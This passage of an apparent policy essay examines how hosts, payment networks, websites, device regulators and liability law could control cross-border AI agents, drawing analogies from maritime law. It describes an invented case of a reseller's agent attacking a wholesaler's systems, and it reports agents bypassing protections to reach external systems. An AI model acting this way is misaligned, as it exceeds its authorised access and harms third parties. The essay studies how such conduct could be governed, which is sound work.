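The case for using hosts comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes four roles for them. A host would protect models from theft, keep high-level records of who used how much computing power, and verify customers' identities and some facts about their work. It could also refuse service to customers who break the rules, or disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and act to stop illicit payments.

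Much of this needs no new technology. Hosts already have billing details and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this information would probably let a host tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and estimate how much computing power the job used. To learn more, such as what data the customer trained on, the host would need access to the customer's code and data.

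They were writing about the most advanced models, however, and their measures target customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The pump reseller's server in C only passes text back and forth, because the model runs on the developer's machines in B. The server needs no AI chips, so a host searching for large AI workloads would miss it. The identity checks work much better for agents, because an investigator needs the customer's name whatever the size of the bill.

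The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have put part of this into law. American hosts would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. The department could have barred hosts from serving particular foreign customers. The reporting duty was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order that remained in force, but the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

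Hosts already have some legal duties. American hosts may not serve people on US sanctions lists, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to provide a way to report illegal content. Neither law requires a host to find out whether a customer is running an agent. The proposed American rule would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic ones, at least for the largest AI workloads.

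A host can switch off a customer's server in seconds, but it has little reason to, as in the invented case, and the customer can move to a competitor. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deliberately makes such moves easier, which is good for competition but also helps an operator whom a host has turned away. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will migrate to lenient countries unless many governments adopt similar rules. Shipowners responded to strict flag states in the same way.

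### Payment networks already work across borders

A bank in Brazil and a shop in Japan can both be bound by the same card network's rules, because contracts link both to the network. The network can therefore exclude someone in another country without having police powers there. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since fraud and disputed purchases cost its members money.

Mastercard and Visa, the two largest card networks, launched schemes for AI agents in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an approved agent a token in place of the card number, and the cardholder can limit what the agent may buy with it. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from a malicious bot. These schemes identify only the agents that join, so an agent outside them can still type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the shop may mistake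 it for the cardholder.

Card networks have more experience of excluding sellers. When a bank drops a merchant for fraud or for breaking the network's rules, it adds the merchant to a list that Mastercard runs. Other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. This resembles a regional port ban more than a single detention, because the merchant can't escape it by switching banks. If the reseller took card payments from its own customers, a listing could harm it more than losing a server. But the list doesn't obviously cover misconduct unrelated to card payments.

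Payment controls also miss any harm that involves no payment. The reseller's agent bought nothing from the wholesaler before it attacked, and the only related payment was the reseller's monthly hosting bill, which would have looked normal. An operator can also pay in cryptocurrency if a host accepts it. The networks are much more useful against agents that buy, sell or steal than against agents that break into computers.

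### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

A website is the last place where someone could refuse an agent before it does harm. Websites have usually relied on a file called robots.txt, which names the bots the owner wants to keep out. The file can't enforce the owner's wishes, and it is useless against a bot that gives no name. Engineers at the IETF are working on a stronger method, Web Bot Auth, in which bots sign their requests. This helps websites recognise agents whose operators want them recognised. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in a dispute over whether other agents must identify themselves.

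Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify the assistant openly and that Perplexity had refused.

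The argument centred on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to a website to describe itself. If Comet's string had shown that a user had switched on an agent, Amazon could have blocked the agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the agent.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The appeals court suspended the injunction and then overturned it on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

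In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's assistant. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person, and the judges regarded the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly, because on Amazon's reading ordinary shoppers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself.

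The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as gaining access. An agent that browses from its supplier's own servers could be such a case, since its requests would reach Amazon without passing through the user's computer. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

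Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

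Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see people's passwords. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon turned to its terms because Muse gave no name that robots.txt could exclude.

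In the western states that this court covers, the hacking law probably gives a website no general way to make a browser-based agent identify itself, but the website can require it by contract. That contract binds the customer, so Amazon's surest way to enforce it is to close the account of a shopper who may not know how browsers identify themselves to websites. It is less clear that the contract binds the company that designed the agent not to identify itself.

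Amazon did recognise Muse, which suggests that a large company with enough engineers can often spot an agent that gives no name. A pump wholesaler probably can't. A large company's refusal also has more effect, because an agent that can't use Amazon is much less useful to its owner, whereas the reseller's agent would get its prices from another wholesaler. Small websites could gain some of Amazon's leverage by buying protection from a security company that blocks the same agents on thousands of sites.

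### China tests the device before it goes on sale

On 6 November 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other devices with a built-in AI agent. Such devices already need a licence to connect to the country's networks. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the licensing tests must now check how the agent and the device work together. Manufacturers must also have the device assessed for its potential use in fraud and its ability to prevent fraud. If a device changes significantly after approval, the manufacturer must inform the ministry and test it again as required.

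Under the notice, agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code "with reference to" the voluntary national standards published in June. This wording is weaker than the "must" that applies to testing, but a manufacturer that needs the ministry's approval still has a good reason to include the codes. Phones could bring far more codes into use than the 2,000 or so that the organisers gave out in July.

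Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) describes two further measures. Before offering users a device upgrade over the internet, a manufacturer must prepare a plan and have experts assess it. This is sensible because an update can turn an approved agent into a different one. The ministry will also encourage app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. A Chinese shopping app could then refuse agents openly, and a phone maker would know in advance, which might avoid some of the confusion between Amazon and Meta.

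This is the closest of the five to a port inspection. An official can test a physical product, and a manufacturer that fails loses access to one of the world's largest phone markets, wherever its head office is. But the inspection covers only agents that come with a device. The reseller's agent ran on a server, so it would not have needed a phone licence. Similarly, Apple and Google can remove an agent's app from their stores, but the operator can usually offer the same agent through a website.

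### Which sanctions would the operator notice?

Detaining a ship hurts its owner, but stopping one instance of an agent barely hurts its operator, who can start another with the same fault.

Suppose proper safeguards for the reseller's agent cost $3,000 a year, mostly to pay someone to restrict what the agent can do and check its logs. Without the safeguards, there is a 10% chance each year that the agent misbehaves and a gatekeeper acts, so the expected yearly cost is 10% of the loss. The figures below are invented.

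| Sanction | Loss to the firm | Expected cost of neglect | Cheaper choice if safeguards cost $3,000 | Cheaper choice if they cost $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host stops one instance | $5 | $0.50 | Neglect | Neglect |
| Host closes the account, and the firm moves to another host | $600 | $60 | Neglect | Neglect |
| All the main hosts suspend the firm for a month | $12,000 | $1,200 | Neglect | Safeguards |
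| Banks stop processing the firm's card sales | $35,000 | $3,500 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

With safeguards at $3,000 and a 10% chance of a sanction, the loss must exceed $30,000 before the firm has a financial reason to comply. If the chance were only 5%, the loss would have to exceed $60,000, which is more than the firm's assets of $40,000, so raising the fine would achieve nothing. The gatekeepers would have to catch more violations, or somebody would have to make safeguards cheaper. A developer or host could do so by building safeguards into its standard service and switching them on by default.

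A sanction therefore has to fall on something the operator can't easily replace. An account qualifies only if the host has checked who owns it; otherwise the operator can open another under a new name. Money qualifies if a gatekeeper already holds it, for example as a deposit. Computing power is cheap for the reseller's one agent, but limiting it would hurt an operator with ten thousand agents. Market access is often worth the most, because losing access to a marketplace or card payments can end a business.

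Suspension can also last until the owner fixes the problem, which is the most useful feature of detention. A host could keep the reseller's account closed until the firm shows that the agent can no longer log in to other companies' systems. An honest firm could do this in a day, so a refusal would give the host reason to distrust the firm.

### The five chokepoints compared

| Chokepoint | Must violators pass it? | Can the keeper recognise them? | Has it the power and a reason to refuse? | Does refusal cost more than compliance? |
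|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, unless they use open weights | Often, from the instructions and replies | Yes, unless the developer is the violator | Often, if other developers refuse too |
| Host | Yes, unless they own their computers | It knows who pays, but rarely what the agent does | It has the power but little reason | Rarely, while other hosts accept them |
| Payment network | Only if they use cards or banks | Yes, for agents in its scheme | Yes, when fraud costs its members money | Usually for sellers, less often for buyers |
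| Website or platform | Yes, to act on that site | Large platforms often can, small sites rarely | Yes, though the reason may be commercial | Only on sites they can't replace |
| Device or app store | Only if the agent reaches users that way | Yes, by testing before sale | Yes, where the law requires approval | Yes, for the manufacturer or app maker |

In the reseller's case, the developer in B is best placed to turn the agent away. It could see the attack taking shape, and if it cut the firm off, the firm would have to rebuild its agent around another model. The host in C is the next best placed, and a legal duty to act on credible complaints would strengthen its position more than any new technology would.

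Avoiding one of these checks can also expose an operator to another. An operator who switches to open weights to avoid the developer still needs AI chips to run a capable model. If the operator rents them, the host can see a much larger AI workload than the reseller's small server produced, which makes the kind of monitoring that Heim and colleagues proposed more useful. An operator who owns the chips avoids both the developer and the host, but needs more money and a building to house the chips.

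### Private firms as police

Port inspectors work for governments, but the gatekeepers for AI agents would mostly be companies, whose motives are less clear. Amazon has real security worries, but it also sells advertising aimed at human shoppers and launched its own agent products in 2025. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to keep agents out so that shoppers keep seeing adverts and suggestions for extra purchases. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

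Other companies have made different choices. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, reported that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Walmart, Best Buy and others have agreed with Meta to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents.

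These policies depend at least as much on business interests as on how well an agent behaves. That weakens them as a means of enforcement, because an operator whom Yelp turns away for not paying learns nothing about safety. The policies also give dominant companies a respectable excuse for excluding rivals. Regulators could test that excuse by checking whether the company's own agent meets the conditions it sets for others. If Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, it should admit any agent that does both, or give another reason.

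Gatekeepers also make mistakes. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that websites sometimes mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* says that publishers already block people who use AI to read and analyse single articles, and warns that the same reasoning could lead them to block the software that reads pages aloud to blind users. A small business that loses its host or its card payments by mistake may close before it can show that it did nothing wrong.

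Maritime law gives the accused more protection, since SOLAS entitles a ship to compensation if inspectors unduly detain or delay it. The Digital Services Act gives EU customers some protection by requiring hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend an account over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. A law that requires hosts or payment networks to shut out bad agents should also provide a quick appeal, and compensation when the company was careless. It should protect companies that act reasonably on good evidence, or they will exclude either nobody or everyone who looks slightly risky.

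The last drawback is the loss of anonymity. Identity checks change little at banks, which already know their customers' names, but hosts also rent servers to people with good reasons to hide, such as dissidents. If host C must check every customer's identity, a government could demand the list. If C must also switch off agents at a foreign state's request, that state could use the procedure against its critics. C could reduce this danger by acting only on conduct that is also a crime under its own law, a test that many countries already apply to extradition.

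Websites can ask for identification only when an agent tries to log in, spend money or change records. That would still have stopped the reseller's agent at the wholesaler's login page. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. A rule limited to logins, payments and changes would not affect most of the reading that people do through agents.

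## What made shipowners comply and pay?

A port inspector can make an owner repair a ship, but can't compensate a hotel for oil on its beach. For compensation, victims have relied on courts that seize ships and on insurers that pay even when the ship has sunk. Insurers and surveyors can also keep an unsafe ship out of trade before it harms anyone.

### Suing the ship

An ordinary lawsuit needs a defendant whom the court can reach, but an in rem action is a lawsuit against a thing, such as a ship. Suppose a cargo ship wrecks a pier and sails away, and the register lists its owner only as a company with no known staff. The pier's owner can wait until the ship calls at a port in another country, show the court there that it has a claim for $3 million, and ask for the ship's arrest. A court officer serves the warrant on the ship itself, traditionally by fixing it to the mast, and the ship must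 stay where it is.

The pier's owner doesn't need to know who is behind the company, because anyone who wants the ship back has to come forward. The shipowner usually comes forward with security, such as a bank guarantee or a letter in which the ship's insurer promises to pay whatever the court awards, up to an agreed sum. The ship can then leave, and the claim continues against the security. A ship that earns $20,000 a day would lose $14.6 million in earnings if it were held for two years until trial, so its owner will almost certainly provide security for a $3 million claim.

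If nobody provides security, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the creditors. Damage and unpaid wages commonly create a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the ship and follows it to a new owner. A private sale or a new flag doesn't remove the lien, but a sale by the court does. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, points out that maritime law gives accident victims and employees priority over creditors who chose to do business with the ship, whereas company law usually ranks accident victims near the bottom. The order varies between countries, but a bank that lends against a ship often ranks behind the victims of a collision, so it has good reason to insist that the owner buy insurance.

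Some countries treat the ship itself as a defendant. Many others let a claimant arrest it as security for a claim against its owner, which has much the same effect in port. Some countries also let the claimant arrest another ship with the same owner. Shipowners have responded by putting each ship into a separate company, so that a claimant can arrest only one.

Arrest also fails if the ship gets away or is worth too little. In 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* spilled oil off Tobago while a tug was towing it. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT receives nearly 44m in compensation for 2024 Tobago oil spill* reports that the tug escaped from arrest that November and that investigators still didn't know for certain who owned the barge. But Trinidad and Tobago received nearly TT$44 million, because governments had already created an international fund that could pay even if no one caught the ship.

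### Why owners could limit what they owed

Shipowners have long had the right to limit their liability for an accident to a fixed sum, even if the damage is much greater. American law traditionally set the limit at the value of the ship after the accident, plus its earnings from the voyage. Most other maritime countries now base it on the ship's size.

In March 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. Britain had another of the owner's tankers, the *Lake Palourde*, arrested in Singapore, and the company eventually paid £3 million to settle the British and French claims. If the company had owned only the *Torrey Canyon*, the two governments would have had no other ship to arrest.

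Limits on liability let owners invest in a ship without risking everything else they had. Anderson argues that maritime law had developed limited liability and most other features of the modern corporation before business corporations became common. A limit also makes liability easier to insure, because the insurer knows the maximum it might have to pay.

Victims bear any loss above the limit, and an owner who expects this has less reason to be careful. But removing the limit would achieve little against a company whose only ship has sunk. A victim is usually better off with a limited claim on a solvent insurer than with an unlimited claim on a company with no assets. The limit still has to be high enough to cover most accidents, so $50 was plainly too low.

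### The bargain over oil spills

The *Torrey Canyon* oil spill led governments to adopt the Civil Liability Convention in 1969. A second treaty in 1971 added a compensation fund, and protocols in 1992 raised the limits of both treaties and widened their scope. By the end of 2024 the current fund had 122 member states, according to the *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026) from the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills.

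The treaties work as a bargain between owners, insurers and victims:

- The ship's registered owner is strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The owner escapes liability only in a few cases, such as an act of war.
- In return, the owner can limit its liability. It loses that right if it caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result.
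- A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk as cargo must have insurance or other security up to the limit.
- Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which can't refuse to pay because the owner has gone bankrupt or missed a premium.
- The tanker must carry a certificate of its insurance. Member states must require one from any such tanker that uses their ports, even if its flag state hasn't joined the treaty.

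The insurance requirement lets a victim start with the insurer named on the certificate, so it matters much less if the registered owner is obscure. *The Role of Insurance* (2011) credits these provisions for the regime's success in compensating victims. They work only if the insurer is real and has enough money, and fraudulent insurers have since exploited ports that accept certificates without checking them.

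The limit depends on the tanker's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The treaty states it in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on a basket of major currencies and worth roughly $1.40. For a tanker of between 5,000 and 140,000 gross tons, the limit since 2003 has been:

Owner's limit in SDR = 4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000)

Liability is limited to 4.51 million SDR for smaller tankers and 89.77 million SDR for larger ones. If the loss exceeds the limit, the fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR per spill. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund. Some countries have also joined a supplementary fund that raises the maximum total to 750 million SDR.

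Small tankers can cause spills that cost far more than their owners' low liability limits. Under a voluntary agreement, the owners reimburse the fund for part of what it pays. The IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2019* (2021) explains that this raises the most an owner pays to 20 million SDR for any ship of up to 29,548 gross tons, the size at which the liability formula gives the same figure. Many owners have to join in practice. The Norwegian insurer Gard normally requires it of those it covers, according to its *Risks covered*. Another arrangement divides the overall cost between shipping and oil companies. If either side has borne more than 60% of the total, the insurers and the fund must restore the balance, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025).

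### How the *Erika*'s victims got their money

The *Erika* broke in two in the Bay of Biscay on 12 December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. There was no ship left to arrest and at first no known owner to sue, but its insurer, Steamship Mutual, was easy to find. In March 2000 a French court limited the owner's liability to €12.8 million and accepted the insurer's written guarantee for the whole sum.

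By October 2009 claimants had asked for €388.9 million. IOPC Funds (2009) reported that the insurer had paid €12.8 million and the fund €116.9 million, a total of €129.7 million on 5,939 claims. Tourism businesses received €76.1 million, more than twice the amount paid on clean-up claims. Claimants had to prove that the spill caused their losses. For example, a tourist train operator received compensation for 2000 but not the €69,625 it claimed for 2001, because a court found that the 2001 losses were not closely enough linked to the spill.

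Payment was slow. In September 2002, nearly three years after the sinking, claimants had received only €47 million, and the fund's director proposed keeping payments at 80% of each assessed loss, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2002). The fund had to hold money back because it didn't yet know whether valid claims would exceed the overall limit. It began paying in full in April 2003, helped by the French government and the oil company Total, which had two of the largest claims and agreed to be paid after the other claimants.

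The tanker *Prestige*, which broke up and sank off Spain in November 2002, did far more damage. The overall compensation limit was 135 million SDR for both spills, but it was converted at different exchange rates.

| | *Erika*, 1999 | *Prestige*, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross tonnage | 19,666 | 42,820 |
| Oil spilled | About 19,800 tonnes | About 63,200 tonnes |
| Owner's limit | €12.8 million | €22.8 million |
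| Overall limit, including the fund | €184.8 million | €171.5 million |
| Size of the loss | €388.9 million claimed by 2009 | €1.57 billion awarded to Spain |

IOPC Funds (2016) put the level of payments for the *Prestige* at 15%, or 30% under certain conditions. Offshore Energy's *Spain to Receive USD 1.8 Bn in Damages for Prestige Oil Spill* reported that a Spanish court ordered the captain and the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club, to pay the €1.57 billion. Spain then had to pursue the club through the English courts, where the club contested the judgment for years. The treaties thus worked well for the *Erika*'s thousands of small claimants but covered only about a ninth of Spain's award. Governments created the supplementary fund in 2003 to close much of that gap.

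### Insurers and certifiers

The owners of most large ships buy liability insurance from a P&I (protection and indemnity) club, a mutual insurer owned by its members. The twelve clubs in the main international group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Because members pay for each other's accidents, they have a financial reason to exclude a careless owner. A club can also raise an owner's premium or send its own surveyor aboard.

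The clubs normally require a ship to stay "in class", meaning it keeps its classification society's certificate. If a society withdraws a ship's class, the owner is likely to lose the insurance too, and without insurance a tanker can't get the certificate it needs to enter port. Banks and cargo owners also usually ask for both class and insurance. A surveyor's refusal can therefore do more damage than a few days' detention in port.

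This power matters because many owners do nothing about safety until they face losing class, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*. But the shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a society that demands an expensive repair may lose the customer to a more lenient one. Four societies had classed the *Erika* at different times, and Cariou and Wolff's inspection data show that ships in poor condition generally changed society more often.

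The *Erika*'s last classification society was the Italian society RINA. In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA, Total, the shipowner's representative and the president of the management company. It fined RINA and Total €375,000 each and the two individuals €75,000 each. It also made all four jointly liable for €192.8 million in damages, so RINA could have had to pay far more than its fine. Total paid the French government its €153.9 million share of the damages. In 2011 the fund, the insurer, RINA and Total settled so that the remaining victims could be paid quickly (IOPC Funds, *Decision ID*, 2011). France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

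English judges had been much more protective of classification societies. In 1994 and 1995 they considered the case of the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship that developed cracks in its hull. A society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs, but after the owner objected he let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank within days with a cargo worth about $6 million. Limits on the shipowner's liability kept its payment to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest and lost. According to Mondaq's summary, Lord Steyn argued that liability would raise the societies' insurance costs, which they would try to pass on to shipowners, and would upset the way shipping treaties divided losses between shipowners and cargo owners.

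That argument is reasonable for cargo owners, who can insure their goods and negotiate a contract, but much weaker for a hotel on the French coast. Some governments at the 2008 meeting of the fund's committee nevertheless worried about the Paris judgment, because the Civil Liability Convention concentrates claims on the owner and shields several other parties. Concentrating claims makes them quicker and avoids the expense of several insurance policies against the same spill. But it also means a careless certifier may lose only its reputation, which is a poor deterrent if its customers want leniency.

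Letting the owner pay the certifier is probably workable if somebody else checks the results. Port inspectors do this when they score each classification society on its ships' records, and the clubs have their own money at stake. After the *Erika*, the EU also tightened its rules on these societies, which can now lose their EU approval or be fined for poor work.

### Two rules against dumping oil

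Before the 1950s, tanker crews routinely washed out empty cargo tanks with sea water and pumped the oily mixture overboard. About 0.4% of a cargo clings to the tanks, or 400 tonnes of oil on an average voyage, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Tankers were discharging at least a million tonnes a year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

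MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, addressed the problem with two kinds of rule. One limited how much oil crews could discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, they could leave no visible oil on the water. Farther out, they could discharge up to 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on any one voyage without cargo. For a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tonnes, that meant less than 7 tonnes instead of 400.

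The other rule required owners to fit their ships with specific equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only sea water, so the water never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil, which the crew can then unload with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

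In a 1994 article, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared how well tankers followed the two rules. Tanker operators widely ignored the discharge limits, but owners almost universally fitted the equipment, even though it was the more expensive option. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful discharge procedures could save $17,000 a voyage by keeping oil on board. Oil companies supported the discharge limits partly because of this saving. But independent shipowners often carried someone else's oil, so the saving may have gone to the customer.

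Mitchell explains compliance by who could see a violation and when. A crew could dump oil at night, far from land, and had a new opportunity on every voyage. A patrol aircraft might find the slick but not the ship that left it. Even if it identified the ship, only the flag state could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit beyond coastal waters. Inspectors at the next loading port could treat suspiciously clean tanks as evidence of dumping, but oil-exporting countries had little reason to check for dumping that polluted other countries' beaches.

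A missing ballast tank, by contrast, is obvious to anyone who inspects the ship. To operate without the tank, an owner needed a shipyard to build an illegal tanker, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Each had something to lose by agreeing and could refuse before the ship sailed. Ports could also detain the ship later. Mitchell (1994) writes that the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations", which made them less dependent on catching and punishing offenders.

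Segregated tanks provide the best evidence for this explanation. Owners might have adopted crude oil washing anyway because it recovers oil they can sell, but segregated tanks brought them no financial benefit. But better equipment rules were hard to negotiate. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes more than fifteen years of failed policies before the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate of stricter rules. Shipping countries accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

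It is also easier to make shipowners install equipment than to make sure it is used properly. Ships now carry systems that kill organisms in their ballast water to avoid spreading invasive species. MarineLink describes a study of 228 ships from 2017 to 2023 in which nearly all met the limits for microbes and small organisms, but almost half the samples exceeded the limit for larger ones. These systems have to work properly on every voyage. Rules about equipment therefore work best when the equipment needs little cooperation from the crew, as with segregated tanks, which keep oil and water apart by design.

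Crews still dump oil. *The problem of small-scale marine oil spills discharged by unattributable vessels* (Al-Kamzari, Carrick and Gray, 2025) reviews spills that nobody can trace to a ship. Standard Club (2009), a P&I club, found that common causes of pollution offences included environmental systems that existed only on paper and crew members who mistakenly thought they were helping the company by cutting corners. An owner may provide the right equipment and manual but leave the crew too busy to follow the manual.

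### Which conditions each mechanism met

| Mechanism | Must violators pass it? | Can the keeper recognise them? | Has it the power and a reason to refuse? | Does refusal cost more than compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship arrest | Yes, if the ship survives and calls where a court will act | Yes, once the claimant has identified the ship | Yes, because the claimant starts the case and the court can hold the ship | Yes for a valuable ship, no for one near scrap value |
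| Insurance certificate | Yes, for tankers using members' ports | Yes, if the port checks the insurer | Yes, since the port's own coast is at risk | Yes, because the tanker can't unload there |
| P&I club | Yes, for owners who need reputable cover | Often, from surveys and past claims | Yes, because members share the losses | Yes, unless a weaker insurer will do |
| Classification society | Yes, for almost any insured ship | Yes, if the survey is thorough | It has the power, but the owner pays its fees | Yes, unless another society accepts the ship |
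| Discharge limits | No, crews can dump oil far from any inspector | Rarely | Often only the flag state could prosecute | Rarely, since the chance of punishment was small |
| Required equipment | Yes, at the shipyard and in every port | Yes, by looking | Yes, for builders, certifiers, insurers and ports | Yes, because the ship can't trade without it |

Most of these mechanisms work least well on cheap old ships. An owner who pays cash for one has no bank requiring good insurance and a respected classification society, and can abandon the ship if a claim exceeds its scrap value.

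## Who pays or is punished when an AI agent does harm abroad?

A court can't imprison an AI agent, and under current law the agent has no assets of its own to pay a claim. A victim therefore needs a person or company to sue. In a cross-border case, the party most clearly at fault may be abroad or have almost no money, while the party with money may have done nothing unlawful.

### Grounds for a claim today

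| Party | Usual ground | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| User | Negligence or deliberate misuse | The user gave careless or harmful instructions |
| Operator | Negligence, contract or data protection law | The operator set up or supervised the agent carelessly, or broke a specific duty |
| Developer | Negligence or product liability | The developer was careless, or the product was defective |
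| Importer | Product liability | The importer brought a defective product into the market |

The wholesaler in country D would most obviously sue the pump reseller in country A. The reseller gave an agent internet access without stopping it from logging in to other companies' systems, which looks careless. But the wholesaler's $2 million loss consists of missed sales, and English courts, for example, rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. French courts are more willing to. The developer in country B would be harder to hold liable, because it supplied a general tool and didn't choose the victim.

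Under agency law, a company is liable for what its human agents do within their authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, but courts can reach a similar result by treating its acts as the company's own. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was easy to connect to the airline because it was on the airline's own website.

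A software supplier can also be an agent in the legal sense. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells screening tools, had acted as the agent of the employers that used them. That argument rested on American anti-discrimination law, so it would not help the wholesaler.

### Can a defendant blame the AI?

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow but targeted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a labour federation among the bill's supporters and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents. The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

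Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. If country B were California, the developer could not use the defense that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that nobody would expect a request for cheap pumps to end in an attack on a wholesaler. That argument gets weaker with each published incident of an agent working around a restriction.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* states that AI agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities". On 8 October 2026 Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI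 Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems such as Hugging Face's.

The ICO's statement leaves open which company must comply. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Suppose the reseller's agent had opened the wholesaler's customer accounts and copied names nobody asked for. The reseller chose the task, but the developer shaped how the agent did it. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the ICO asked for evidence on this question, security and logging by 20 November, and will use the answers in a statutory code. The ICO has already said that users can't always carry the burden of governance. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*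 infers that more of it may fall on suppliers.

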